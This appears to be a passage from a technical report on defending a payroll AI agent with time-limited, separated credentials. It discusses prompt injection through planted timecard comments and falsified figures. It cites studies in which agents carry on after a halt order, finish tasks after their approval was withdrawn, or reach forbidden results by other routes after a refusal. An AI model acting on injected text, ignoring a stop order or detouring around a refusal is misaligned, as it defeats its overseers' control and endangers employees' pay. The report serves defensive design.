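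Attackers can also try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark of strong attacks in which one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so attacks on some tasks seem to fail however often they are repeated. The payroll schedule helps a little because an agent that runs 26 times a year gives an attacker fewer chances to learn from failure than one that answers questions all day. However, an attacker could plant several comments for the same run.

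Evidence on newer models is mixed. Willison (2026) describes a test in which people tried 6,000 times by email to get a secret out of an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and failed every time. The assistant had explicit rules against revealing credentials or obeying commands in emails. But *Render Before Reading* (2026) found that in one test task, an ordinary-looking invoice with a request added at the bottom worked against the later Claude Opus 4.7, while more elaborate attacks often failed.

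Falsified figures may be harder to resist than requests for secrets. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested text planted in the documents that models use for industrial tasks such as procurement and customs classification. The planted text succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. Attacks that falsified information worked best, succeeding 74% of the time in procurement. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent picks the right action and recipient but sends the wrong amount because someone planted a false correction in the data. A timecard comment claiming 20 hours of missed overtime could work the same way without looking like a command.

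Separate credentials can limit what a successful injection does. The payroll company could divide the agent's work among three accounts:

- The reading account sees timecard comments and other free text. It can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as employee number and hours.
- The calculating account sees the completed forms, salaries and tax settings, and can write the draft payroll.
- The paying account can send an approved payment file to the bank, and nothing else.

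Each account needs its own agent session, because a single agent holding all three credentials would be no safer than before. Each credential can also have its own window. The payment credential has to work only during the final hour, so the time in which anyone can send money falls from six hours to one.

How the company divides work among its agents matters more than how many it has. *GreyZone* (2026) tested a banking assistant with specialised agents for accounts, transactions and payments. A note in an invoice led the assistant to select the wrong payee, because the payment agent read the invoice. The assistant then asked the user to confirm, as its instructions required, and the run ended before any money moved. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. The confirmation would have prevented the payment only if the user had noticed the wrong name.

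In the payroll design, an instruction hidden in a comment can reach only the reading account, which can't change salaries or pay anyone. However, 20 false hours would still be a valid entry in the "hours" field. Separating the accounts stops an attacker from taking over the payment step, but false data still needs to be checked against something the attacker can't edit, such as the manager's own record of approved overtime.

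### Limits on the payments themselves

The manager could approve a total in advance and have the bank reject any file that differs from it by more than 1%, or £24,000. The company could also flag any employee whose pay changes by more than 10%. The table shows how both limits perform on invented errors and frauds.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the total | Does the 1% limit catch it? | Does the 10% limit catch it? |
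|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays everyone twice | +£2.4 million | Yes | Yes |
| A misplaced decimal point gives one employee ten times the right pay | +£10,800 | No | Yes |
| The agent overpays 600 employees by £30 each | +£18,000 | No | No |
| Someone adds a fictitious employee | +£1,200 | No | No, there is no earlier pay to compare |
| A thief redirects one employee's wages | None | No | No |
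| A thief redirects everyone's wages | None | No | No |

Both limits miss the most serious fraud, because redirecting money doesn't change the amounts. The approval has to cover the accounts as well:

1. The payroll database, and not the agent, builds the final list of names, accounts and amounts. It marks every line whose account is new since the last run.
2. The manager checks the marked lines against the list of changes that staff have confirmed by phone, then approves the file.
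3. The database calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one digit.
4. The bank, or a gateway in front of it, accepts one file with that fingerprint and rejects everything else.

This would catch the redirected wages and the fictitious employee if the manager looks at the marked lines, but only the separate recalculation would catch the £30 overpayments.

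An agent's signature does not replace the manager's check. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed mandates to show what a customer authorised. Prompt injection misled the agent before it signed, so the signatures were valid but the mandates did not match what the customer wanted.

The agent must also be unable to change the limits. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models tested at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps. Checking payments one at a time is also not enough, because 2,000 small payments can each look reasonable. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. Payroll is easier than most cases because the company knows the full list of payments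 before sending any. An operation budget of one payment file per window adds a second barrier if the fingerprint check fails.

After the window closes, a separate program with read-only access should compare the bank's record of payments with the approved file. This reconciliation would reveal a second file or an altered amount. It would miss the redirected wages in the worked example, because the approved file contained the thief's account and the two records would match. The program should therefore also compare each account with the last one staff confirmed. If the program runs on Thursday afternoon, before the bank pays anyone, the company may still be able to stop a bad payment, whereas at the end of the month it can only try to recover the money.

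### Changes that outlast the window

Someone with access for a few minutes can make a change that lasts for months. In the Canadian campaign, stolen login tokens stopped working after about 30 days if the thieves did not keep up their access. But the thieves had also changed some victims' passwords or second login steps, so they could still get into those accounts after the tokens had expired as designed.

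The most obvious lasting change the agent could make at the payroll company is to create a new credential with no time limit. The company can prevent this by barring the agent's accounts from creating credentials. The bar needs to be broad enough to cover resetting employees' passwords and changing the email addresses that receive reset links, because an account that can do either can in effect create credentials.

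A scheduled task on the agent's machine is harder to block with permissions. It could start at 9:01 a.m. on every payroll Thursday and use the agent's own credential, so it would pass every time check. Deleting the machine after each run and building the next one from a clean copy removes the task, unless the agent can edit the copy. If the agent keeps notes between runs, a poisoned note could also affect every later payroll. Kim and colleagues describe this kind of attack, called memory poisoning, in which an attacker puts false knowledge or instructions in an agent's stored memory. The agent should start each run with notes that a person has approved.

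The most direct way to steal is to alter the payroll data. A fictitious employee would receive £31,200 over 26 runs, and no real employee would notice missing pay. The earlier example AWS policy allows the agent to update any item in the payroll table, so if that table also holds bank details, the agent or a thief with its credential can change them. The company should keep bank details and the employee list in separate tables that the agent can only read.

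It can then compare those tables, along with its lists of accounts and keys, before and after each window. Because of the freeze, nobody should be able to change bank details between Monday morning and the end of Thursday's run, so any difference means something has gone wrong.

### Whether to hide or vary the schedule

A thief who has copied the agent's credential can wait until payday to use it, and an outsider can find out the date by asking. The sample email in Microsoft's account of the Canadian attacks asks the personnel department to confirm the next payment date.

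The company can't hide payday, but it could vary the day of the run. Suppose it secretly chose a day at random from Monday to Thursday of the second week. A thief who didn't know the day would have a one-in-four chance of finding the window open on the first try, whereas a fixed Thursday window would let the same thief in every time. A failed attempt would set off the alarm, and the company could revoke the credential before the run.

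Restricting the credential to set windows helps, but only against a thief who has it and can't see the agent at work. Anyone who can read the agent's logs will know when it starts. Employees would also have to submit their hours before Monday every time, and the manager would have to be available on all four days.

Varying the day of the run doesn't protect against an altered bank account or a planted comment, because both take effect whenever the next run happens. PNC's *Cyber Fraud Resource Guide*, written for the bank's customers, makes this point about fraud against companies that pay suppliers. The criminals don't need to know the amount or date of the next payment, because they ask for all future payments to go to a new account.

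For most companies, restricting the paying credential to one approved file is a better use of effort than a secret schedule. A thief who held that credential until payday could send only the company's own payroll. A fixed window also lets payroll staff plan to be available for those six hours to phone an employee or stop a file.

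## When the work does not fit the window

The agent's credential goes dormant at 3 p.m. on payroll Thursday whether or not the agent has finished. If it hasn't, people may get their wages late because of a control meant to protect them. The company can make this rare by choosing a sensible window length, but it also has to decide in advance what happens to a run that is unfinished when the window closes.

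### How long the window should be

Suppose 99% of runs finish within six hours. With 26 runs a year, the company would miss a window about once every four years. If 99.9% finished in time, it would miss one about every 38 years.

Extra hours add little risk by comparison. With a 24-hour revocation delay, the exposure formula given earlier puts the chance that a leaked credential is ever usable at 8.9% for a 6-hour window and 10.7% for a 12-hour window. Each extra hour adds only 0.3 percentage points because most of the risk comes from the delay. The average time for which a thief can use the credential doubles, from 26 minutes to 51, but this matters less than it seems because a thief can do serious harm in minutes and an operation budget stays the same however long the window is.

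The company should therefore err on the side of a longer window. If a 12-hour window would cover 99.9% of runs, it would prevent nine out of ten overruns and add 1.8 points to the risk from a leak. The bank's cut-off limits how late the window can close, so most of the extra hours have to come before 9 a.m. If the company has split the work among three accounts, as described earlier, only the calculating account needs the extra hours, and the paying account can keep its one-hour window.

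More time helps only if the run is slow. If the agent is stuck or the manager is ill, the payroll will still be unfinished after 12 hours.

The company also can't learn from paydays alone whether it has reached 99%. After a year of 26 runs without an overrun, the true overrun rate could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 successful runs in a row, or more than 11 years. The company can get 312 timings much sooner by having the agent calculate each of the past year's payrolls 12 times on a copy of the data. These timings are not fully independent and leave out the manager's and the bank's steps, but they would show whether the agent sometimes takes far longer than usual.

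### Why an agent's run time varies

A script takes about as long each fortnight unless the database is slow, but an agent may take a different route each time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that an agent completed the same programming task three times, in 402, 222 and 259 seconds, with a different solution each time. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive run on a programming problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

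A generous window can accommodate a run that takes twice as long as expected, but the rare, very long runs are harder to plan for. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten agent applications and found that runs lasted from seconds to several hours. Within one run of a programming agent, one call to the language model could take 30 times as long as another of the same kind, depending on how much text the model had to read and write.

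*Presage* (2026) attributes the uncertainty to randomness in the model's output, tool use that depends on the request, and planning that changes as the agent works. Failures add to the uncertainty. According to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), some agents repeat a failing action, accumulating error messages without getting closer to finishing the task. Other agents might never stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a search of agents' code for infinite loops, in which 68 of the main run's 74 alerts were genuine.

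Much of this evidence comes from programming, where tasks vary more than payrolls do. At the example company, the biggest uncertainty may be the manager's review, which takes up half the window.

The company can remove some of the variation by giving routine jobs to ordinary software. A program outside the agent should limit retries and the time spent on each step, and renew the agent's 15-minute access tokens. In the agent tests of *ContractBench* (2026), a task that combined token renewal with request rate limits was the least consistent, with seven models getting different results over three runs. If the agent has no draft by 11:30 a.m., the program that recalculates everyone's pay as a check can produce the draft instead, leaving the unusual cases to payroll staff.

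### Testing whether the tasks always fit

Combi and colleagues describe a test for whether a run will always finish in time, which averages can't show. The test combines a schedule of roles with a plan of tasks. Each task has a minimum and a maximum duration, and the company chooses when it starts but can only observe when it ends. A task must start after the required role is enabled and end before it is disabled. The plan is controllable if some way of choosing start times meets every constraint, however long the tasks turn out to take.

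They prove that a plan is uncontrollable if any task's maximum duration is longer than the period in which its role is enabled. A plan can also fail because tasks that would each fit alone take too long together. Suppose calculation takes 1.5 to 2.5 hours, review one to three hours and payment up to half an hour. The longest run takes exactly six hours, so the payroll always fits if each step starts as soon as the last one ends. If review could take 3.5 hours, the plan would fail the test, even though a typical run would still finish by 2 p.m.

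Controllability comes in three strengths:

- Strong: one fixed timetable works whatever the durations. The company could book the manager for 11:30 a.m. and the payment for 2:30 p.m.
- Dynamic: each decision may depend on what has already happened. Suppose the manager must start within half an hour of the draft's completion. The 11:30 booking fails if the draft is ready at 10:30, but "start when the draft is ready" still works.
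- Weak: a timetable exists for every set of durations, but the company would have to know the durations in advance. This would be the case if the manager also needed an hour's notice of the exact starting time.

A company usually needs dynamic controllability because it can react to a late draft but can't foresee one. Computers can check for this property efficiently, even in large plans.

Combi and colleagues give the example of a train that takes four to five hours from London to Edinburgh, waits at least an hour and returns. The driver's role is enabled from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. If the return also takes up to five hours, the round trip needs up to 11 of those 12 hours, so the train must leave by 9 a.m. A security rule requires anyone who drives both ways to rest for two hours in between, so a train with a single driver would have to leave at exactly 8 a.m. A new payroll control, such as phoning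 employees about changed bank accounts, can use up the spare time in a processing window in the same way.

This model has no branches, but a manager may send a draft back for correction. *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty* (2012) extends the test to plans in which nobody knows in advance which branch the work will take. (An STN, or simple temporal network, is a diagram of events and the time limits between them.) The company would still have to limit the number of corrections, since each one adds another review.

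Both tests also assume that every task has a maximum duration. An agent that could loop forever has none, so the tests prove nothing about it unless the company sets a time limit and has a fallback ready.

### When the window closes during payment

The example agent normally sends the bank one payment file. Suppose instead that the bank takes payments one at a time, at two a second, so that 2,000 payments take 16 minutes and 40 seconds. One Thursday the manager approves the draft late, and the agent starts paying at 2:50:50 p.m. By 3 p.m. it has made 1,100 payments worth £1.32 million, and 900 employees are still waiting for £1.08 million. The closing rule determines what happens to the remaining payments.

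| Closing rule | What happens to the other 900 payments | What a thief with the credential can do after 3 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate cut-off | They wait until someone restores access | Nothing |
| Finish the current payment, start no more | They wait, except for any payment already in progress | Nothing new |
| Finish the approved list, start no other work | The agent completes them by 3:07:30 | Make the payments left on the approved list |
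| Extend the window by 15 minutes | The agent completes them by 3:07:30 | Anything the credential allows, until 3:15 |

An immediate cut-off is the simplest rule and the hardest to abuse. But it may leave the status of one payment unknown if the connection closes after the bank receives the request and before the agent gets the reply.

The effect of letting the agent finish what it has started depends on what counts as one piece of work. If it is a single payment, the rule barely differs from a cut-off. If it is the whole payroll, everyone gets paid, but the bank must know exactly which payments belong to that payroll. Otherwise a thief could start a payroll at 2:59 p.m. and keep adding to it. The company should give the bank the approved list of names, accounts and amounts before the first payment, and the bank should refuse any payment not on it. The rule also needs a deadline, perhaps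 20 minutes, so that the agent doesn't keep its permission all night if a run gets stuck.

A short extension is easier to set up, because the bank only has to change the closing time. It adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that a thief can use a leaked credential. However, it prolongs every permission the credential carries, including access to salaries. The company can limit the extension to the paying account and allow only one per run. If the system extended the window whenever work remained, a looping agent could keep it open indefinitely, so a person should have to approve any longer extension.

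For payroll, finishing the approved list is the best of these rules if the bank supports it. A check before the first payment would be better still. The last safe starting time is 2:43 p.m., so a check at 2:50 would have stopped the agent before it paid anyone. That would leave 2,000 people waiting instead of 900, but staff would know about the problem ten minutes earlier and would not have a partly paid payroll to sort out.

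### Resuming without paying anyone twice

If the bank does cut the run off, somebody has to work out which employees have been paid. A checkpoint, a saved record of progress from which a job can resume, helps. Chang and colleagues argue that agents need checkpoints because long runs are more likely to fail and starting again is expensive. They recommend saving the agent's state during pauses between steps, when there is less temporary data to copy.

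But a checkpoint of the agent's own machine isn't enough. Suppose the last one was taken at 2:55 p.m., when the agent had made 500 payments. If the company restores it and lets the agent continue, 600 employees will be paid twice, at a cost of £720,000. Chang and colleagues point out that an action outside the agent, such as sending an email, becomes part of the state that a restart must take into account. The payroll program should therefore compare its checkpoint with the bank's records before resuming. It should also record each payment before sending it and again after the bank confirms it. Any payment with only the first record should then be checked with the bank.

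All-or-nothing submission avoids partial runs. The company sends the whole payroll as one file, stating the number of payments and the total, and the bank pays only after it has received and checked everything. If the window closes during the upload, the bank discards the incomplete file and pays nobody. The drawback is that one invalid account number could hold up everyone's wages, so the company should have the bank check the file earlier in the day if the bank offers that service.

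Request identifiers make it safe to try again. The sender gives each payment a unique label, such as "14 January 2027, employee 1101", and the bank remembers the labels it has processed. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use such a rule for issuing certificates, and it would work as follows for payments:

1. If the label is new, the bank makes the payment and stores the result.
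2. If the label and the content both match an earlier request, the bank returns the stored result without paying again.
3. If the label matches but the content differs, the bank refuses.

The company could then send all 2,000 payments again, and the bank would make only the missing 900. Under the third step, if the agent recalculates someone's pay as £1,230 after the bank has already paid £1,200, the bank refuses the second request instead of paying both amounts.

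Ordinary software should create the labels from the approved payroll. The labels would not work if an agent created a new one for each attempt, or if the bank deleted old ones before the company tried again. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends that each service state in its contract whether repeating a request is safe and what side effects it has. The company should get this information from its bank before the first run.

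### Cancelled credentials and queued payments

Closing the window stops new requests, but the bank may still be holding earlier ones, and the company normally wants this in-flight work to go ahead. For example, the bank may accept the payroll file at 2:40 p.m. on Thursday and pay employees the next day, when the agent's credential is dormant.

The same delay is a problem if the submitted file is wrong. Suppose staff discover at 3:30 p.m. that the file contains a thief's account number. They revoke the agent's credential and delete its machine, but the file is already in the bank's queue, and the bank has no reason to check the credential again.

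Zhu and Wang give a counterexample with the same structure. An agent leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside service. Its operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's program exit. All three steps succeed, yet a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a finished action. Shutting down the worker would be too crude, because it may also be doing legitimate jobs for someone else. At the bank, a shutdown could stop the company's payments to suppliers along with the payroll.

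They call the missing assurance authorisation quiescence, which means that a withdrawn permission can no longer cause any new action. To confirm it, the company would need all of the following:

- a permanent record that withdraws the permission and prevents anyone from issuing more under it;
- a barrier, which they call a fence, at every resource where the permission could take effect, rejecting all later attempts to use it;
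- a complete list of the services, queues and connections that the work could have reached;
- an exact account of every message in transit, showing whether the receiver accepted it, rejected it or let it expire;
- a receipt for every action that a resource accepted before its fence went up.

A job may continue only if another valid permission covers exactly the same work and the system explicitly switches the job to it.

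Counting messages matters because two accurate reports can together miss a payment in transit. The payroll system may report that its outgoing queue is empty just before it sends a payment, and the bank may report that its incoming queue is empty just before that payment arrives.

The procedure can find that no authority remains, that some does, or that nobody can tell. If nobody can tell, waiting a long time does not establish that no authority remains. If the bank offers no way to query or block a queued file, the company cannot tell whether authority remains and should phone the bank.

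Zhu and Wang tested the scheme on 17 cases, some of which began with a worker that already had a job scheduled. The late action went ahead in both trials where the operator only cancelled the task, and in the one trial where the permission was withdrawn without a fence. When the permission was withdrawn and a fence was in place, the resource refused the action in both trials. It also refused after a restart and when an out-of-date program tried the action. All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separate checking program rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. The tests ran on one local system with harmless stand-ins for real actions. They support the logic of the design, especially the need for a fence, but they don't show that banks or cloud services can provide what it requires.

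If a payment fails at 2:59 p.m. and goes into a retry queue, the queue may resubmit it when the next window opens on 28 January. The credential works then, so the old payment passes the time check. Each queued payment should therefore carry the number of its payroll run, and the bank or a gateway in front of it should refuse payments from earlier runs.

### Checking permission when the payment takes effect

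The company needs a rule that lets a good file go through after 3 p.m. and stops a bad one. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the resource checks permission at the last moment it can still withhold the action. For a payroll file, that moment may come hours after the agent has finished. The check has five conditions.

| Condition | What it could mean for the payroll file |
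|---|---|
| A live grant | The manager has approved the file and has not withdrawn the approval |
| Current premises | Hours and bank details are the same as when the manager approved them |
| Completed dependencies | Staff have confirmed all new accounts by phone |
| A match with the exact action | The file's fingerprint is the one the manager approved |
| An eligible path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this payroll run |

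The company can require an open window only when the agent submits the file, and apply these five conditions when the bank acts on it. The file could then take effect on Friday, unless the manager had withdrawn approval on Thursday evening.

All five facts must belong to the same approval. Suppose the manager approves version 7 of the payroll, then approves a corrected version 8, and then withdraws the second approval. A poorly designed system might check separately whether any approval is still in force and whether version 8 is current. Both checks would pass, because the approval of version 7 still stands and version 8 is the latest version, and the bank would pay version 8 even though its approval had been withdrawn.

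The check and the payment must also happen as one indivisible step. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, systems that rechecked the approval just before acting still went ahead if someone withdrew it between the check and the action.

Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation when one organisation holds the approval and another carries out the action. A reservation is a short-lived permission to perform one exact action once. This would suit the payroll that starts late. At 2:59 p.m. the company could issue a 20-minute reservation for the approved file and still let the agent's credential go dormant at 3 p.m. A thief who stole the reservation could use it only to send the company's own payroll. However, a reservation remains usable until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval before then.

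Window length also matters for reservations, though on a much smaller scale. When 16 workers on a desktop computer made unrelated changes through a single program, almost none of the changes finished with a reservation of 100 milliseconds, nearly 99% finished with one second and all finished with ten. The program was slow to use the reservations. On a cloud server, with a separate program for each worker, more than 95% finished within 100 milliseconds. A company whose payroll often overruns should likewise look for the cause of the delay before adding hours to the window.

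### Whether agents notice a change

An agent that noticed a withdrawn approval could stop on its own. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks. The models' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the software withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, a notice with its next result, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs completed the task without authorisation when the resource did not enforce the rule.

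| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused some requests. The first column is also a harsher measure than it looks, because in many of those runs the agent could not have discovered the change. But even when the agent's ordinary tools would have revealed it, every model completed more than half of the tasks without authority.

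Notices worked well for the three strongest models, but the status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12. The payroll database should therefore attach a notice to its responses when someone withdraws an approval or when the window is about to close, instead of relying on the agent to look up the status. Qwen failed 15 times with a notice, 12 of them because it had sent its change before the notice could arrive, so a notice can't replace the check at the resource.

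When the resource did enforce the rule, it refused the unauthorised changes. In 42 of each model's 108 runs, there was a permitted way forward, such as obtaining newer data, and each model found it in 9 to 30 of those runs. In the other 66, the right response was to stop.

A refusal need not end an agent's work. In a separate test on publishing software fixes, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models lost permission to publish to the live system without being told. After the live system refused them, they published to a test system in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. Using the test system was proper because the instructions named it as the fallback and it had its own approval.

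### Making a refusal final

An agent that is denied access may look for other access that nobody intended it to use. After 3 p.m., the payroll agent might try another tool or account, without malice, because its task is unfinished. NIST's warning about agents that find forgotten credentials applies here too.

The wording of the refusal makes a large difference. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with technical faults in 43 scenarios. All nine models were less likely to try another route after a refusal than after a fault. When a refusal came without a reason, however, they behaved much as they did after a fault. When it came with a tip about recovering from errors, seven of the nine often completed the forbidden action by another route. Programmers add such tips because they help agents get past real faults.

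Lian and colleagues then tried several defences on four models, measuring how often the agents still completed forbidden high-risk actions and how often they recovered from ordinary faults.

| Defence | Forbidden high-risk actions completed | Recovery from faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| No recovery tips in refusals | 18% | 82% |
| No tips, and the refusal covers every route to the same result | 0% | 82% |
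| A structured label that marks the refusal | 44% | 77% |
| A rule in the agent's instructions | 39% | 71% |
| A second model that reviews each action | 7% | 9% |

The zero follows from the design, since the software blocked every later attempt at the forbidden result. It could recognise that result because the researchers had written a test for each scenario. Recognising the forbidden result is the hard part in practice, but payroll is an easy case, because "no payments from the wages account until 28 January" covers every route if the bank enforces it.

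The company's refusal could read: "The payroll window closed at 3 p.m. Do not attempt payroll work by any route before 9 a.m. on 28 January. Stop and report to payroll staff." This message gives the reason and suggests no workaround. If it said only "service unavailable", the agent could mistake the closure for a fault.

The agent also shouldn't be able to grant itself more access. According to *AC4A* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, the safest approach is for a person to create permissions by hand and for a refused agent to ask that person or skip the action. The system can also use a language model to create the missing permissions, but an attacker might manipulate that model through prompt injection.

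An agent may ignore even a clear message to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent agents an order to halt in the middle of a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini carried on in all 40 trials, including the 20 in which they acknowledged the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. These models are old, and newer ones may comply more often. But the software running the agent can also end the session itself, which doesn't require the agent to comply. When it did so as soon as the order appeared, the agent stopped in all 120 trials across six models.

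The payroll company can do the same. The program that runs the agent should end the session the first time a request is refused because the window is closed. That program, not the agent, should then compare the bank's records with the approved payroll and send staff a list of who has been paid, who hasn't, and which payments are still in doubt.

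## Exceptions, and alternatives to a fixed schedule

Some payroll runs never start because the company set the agent's access window from an incorrect calendar and so locked the agent out. The example company's 26 windows for 2027 fall on alternate Thursdays, and employees receive their wages the next day. Ordinary events disrupt that schedule more often than one might expect.

### How a calendar goes wrong

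British clocks go forward on Sunday 28 March 2027, so a schedule that counts hours will open the next window, on 8 April, an hour late. If the company has given the paying account only the final hour, that hour will now run from 3 to 4 p.m. With a bank cut-off at 3:30 p.m., the second half of that hour is useless. The company should store the window as "9 a.m. in London" and have software work out the UTC time for each date.

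Clock changes can also disrupt night jobs. On 28 March the clocks jump from 1 a.m. to 2 a.m., so a window between those times does not open that night. On 31 October that hour occurs twice.

Time zones can also change the day of the week. Suppose the company opens a Sydney office and gives that office's payroll a window from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. on Thursdays, Sydney time. In January, Sydney is 11 hours ahead of UTC. A policy that checks the weekday in UTC would refuse the agent until 11 a.m. Sydney time, when Thursday begins in UTC.

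Late data is harder to plan for. If a depot's timekeeping system breaks down, 150 employees' hours might arrive at 4 p.m. on Thursday, after the window has closed. The company could pay those employees for their contracted hours and correct the difference in the next run, without any extra access. If their hours vary too much for that, the company needs an off-cycle run, one outside the regular schedule.

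Many off-cycle runs don't need the agent. Someone who leaves the day after a run would wait 13 days for the next window, but a payroll clerk can make one final payment with their own login in a few minutes. Paychex already has people handle final paychecks for dismissed employees. Leaving the agent out is the simplest way to handle such exceptions because its credential stays dormant.

A separate security rule can also lock the agent out. NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies, includes a control for disabling accounts after a period of inactivity. The payroll account is idle for 330 hours (13.75 days) between windows. A ten-day limit would disable it after every run. A 14-day limit would leave six hours to spare, so postponing a run by one day would exceed it.

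### A correct policy that locks out payroll

Friday 26 March 2027 is Good Friday, when the example company's bank makes no wage payments. In January, payroll staff promise employees their wages on Thursday 25 March. The payment file therefore has to reach the bank by 3:30 p.m. on Wednesday. Staff update the calendar that starts the agent, but nobody tells the engineer who wrote the access policy, which still opens on Thursday. Wednesday then goes as follows:

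1. At 9 a.m. the agent starts. The payroll database refuses its first request, and the program that runs the agent ends the session.
2. By 9:15 the refusal has reached the log. The out-of-hours alarm treats it as a theft and permanently revokes the credential for calculating pay.
3. At 9:45 a clerk notices that there is no draft payroll. By 10:15 the clerk and an administrator have found the wrong date.
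4. The ordinary program that normally checks the agent's arithmetic produces the draft instead. The manager finishes reviewing it at 1:45 p.m.
5. The manager and the administrator open the paying account from 2 to 2:30 p.m., for that one file. The agent sends it at 2:05.
6. The administrator cancels Thursday's window.

Every component worked as designed. The alarm made the delay worse because correcting the date at 10:15 could not restore a revoked credential. The last step is easy to forget in the relief after payroll goes out. Without it, the paying account would open again on Thursday afternoon, when it would have no legitimate use but a thief could exploit it.

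NIST warns in SP 800-53 that ignoring business needs when setting limits on accounts, including limits by time and day, "could affect system availability". Here the business need was written down, but in a different calendar. The company can avoid this by calculating both calendars from one list of paydays:

- If a payday falls on a bank holiday, move it to the previous working day.
- Open the window on the working day before the payday.

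These two rules give Wednesday 24 March without anyone having to remember Good Friday. The list of holidays still needs checking before each run, because governments sometimes add one. In 2022 the UK gave nine days' notice of a bank holiday for the Queen's funeral.

The alarm should also require a person's approval before revoking anything if an out-of-hours attempt comes from the agent's own machine just after the scheduler has started the agent. This gives an attacker who controls the machine a little more time, but it avoids automatically revoking a working credential because of a scheduling error.

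### Emergency access and extensions

The company needs a procedure for such days in advance, because people about to miss a payday make poor decisions about security. The clerk might let the agent use the clerk's own login. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), from a standards body for online identity, describes this kind of credential sharing as widespread. Its contributors know of insurance companies whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, so the logs attribute the agents' decisions to people. The agent might even ask for the login. NIST's August post on agent identity warns that a feature that lets agents ask users for more information can also be used to request their passwords.

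SP 800-53 distinguishes three kinds of account that are useful here:

- A temporary account meets a short-term need that isn't urgent, and goes through normal approval. An off-cycle run planned for tomorrow belongs here.
- An emergency account responds to a crisis. Its activation may bypass normal approval, which makes it attractive to a thief.
- An account of last resort stays available at all times for occasions such as a network failure, and no automatic rule disables it. The company should give any such account to a named person and never to the agent.

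For a lockout on the day of a run, the company could use the following procedure:

1. A member of the payroll staff makes the request, giving the run, the reason, the account and the time needed. The agent may report that it is locked out, but it cannot make the request.
2. The payroll manager and a system administrator both approve. Each first checks the database's log for the refusal, because a caller who says that payroll is stuck may be lying.
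3. The issuer creates a new credential for that one account, with an end time that nobody can extend without a new request.
4. The system records who asked, who approved, what the credential did and when it stopped working.
5. The next day, somebody who took no part compares that record with the bank's and corrects the calendar.

The manager shouldn't approve alone, because the manager also approves the payments and would then control both the access and the money. Both approvers need deputies, since calendar errors tend to happen around holidays, when people are away. NIST recommends that organizations consider rotating such duties so that two people are less likely to conspire. It also cautions against requiring two approvals where public safety depends on an immediate response. Late wages are serious, but the company can usually wait ten minutes for a second approver.

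The access should last as long as the remaining work, with some slack. In the Good Friday case, that meant half an hour for the paying account and no access to the database. Ending access automatically matters more than setting the exact length. SP 800-53 has a control that removes or disables emergency accounts after a set period "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator", who will be busy with other work after the emergency.

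### What frequent exceptions cost

Extending an open window is much safer than opening a new one. With a 24-hour revocation delay, an extra hour at the end of the payroll window adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance that a thief can use a leaked credential. A separate one-hour window on another day adds 7.4 points, because a thief who copied the credential at any time in the previous 24 hours can use it when the window opens.

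The table applies the earlier formula for a persistent thief, with the same 24-hour delay. In the middle two rows, the exceptions are more than a day from the regular run and from each other.

| One-hour exceptions in each two-week cycle | Share of time the credential works | Chance that a thief can use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| One | 2.1% | 16% |
| Three | 2.7% | 31% |
| One at noon on every weekday except payroll Thursday | 4.5% | 72% |

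In the last row, the exceptions have brought back most of the risk of standing access. Nearly three in four persistent thieves would get in, even though the credential is still dormant more than 95% of the time. A report that gave only the dormancy figure would make the control look effective.

The company can avoid most of this increase by creating a new credential for each exception and destroying it afterward. The regular credential then stays dormant, so a copy of it doesn't work during the extra openings. Somebody could still steal the new credential during its short life or abuse the procedure that creates it.

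Frequent exceptions also weaken the alarm. If staff see a legitimate attempt outside the window every few days, they will assume the next one is legitimate too. The company should therefore count its exceptions and treat a recurring one as a mistake in the schedule. If a depot's hours arrive late every month, the company should move the window later or give the depot an earlier deadline.

### Approval and fatigue

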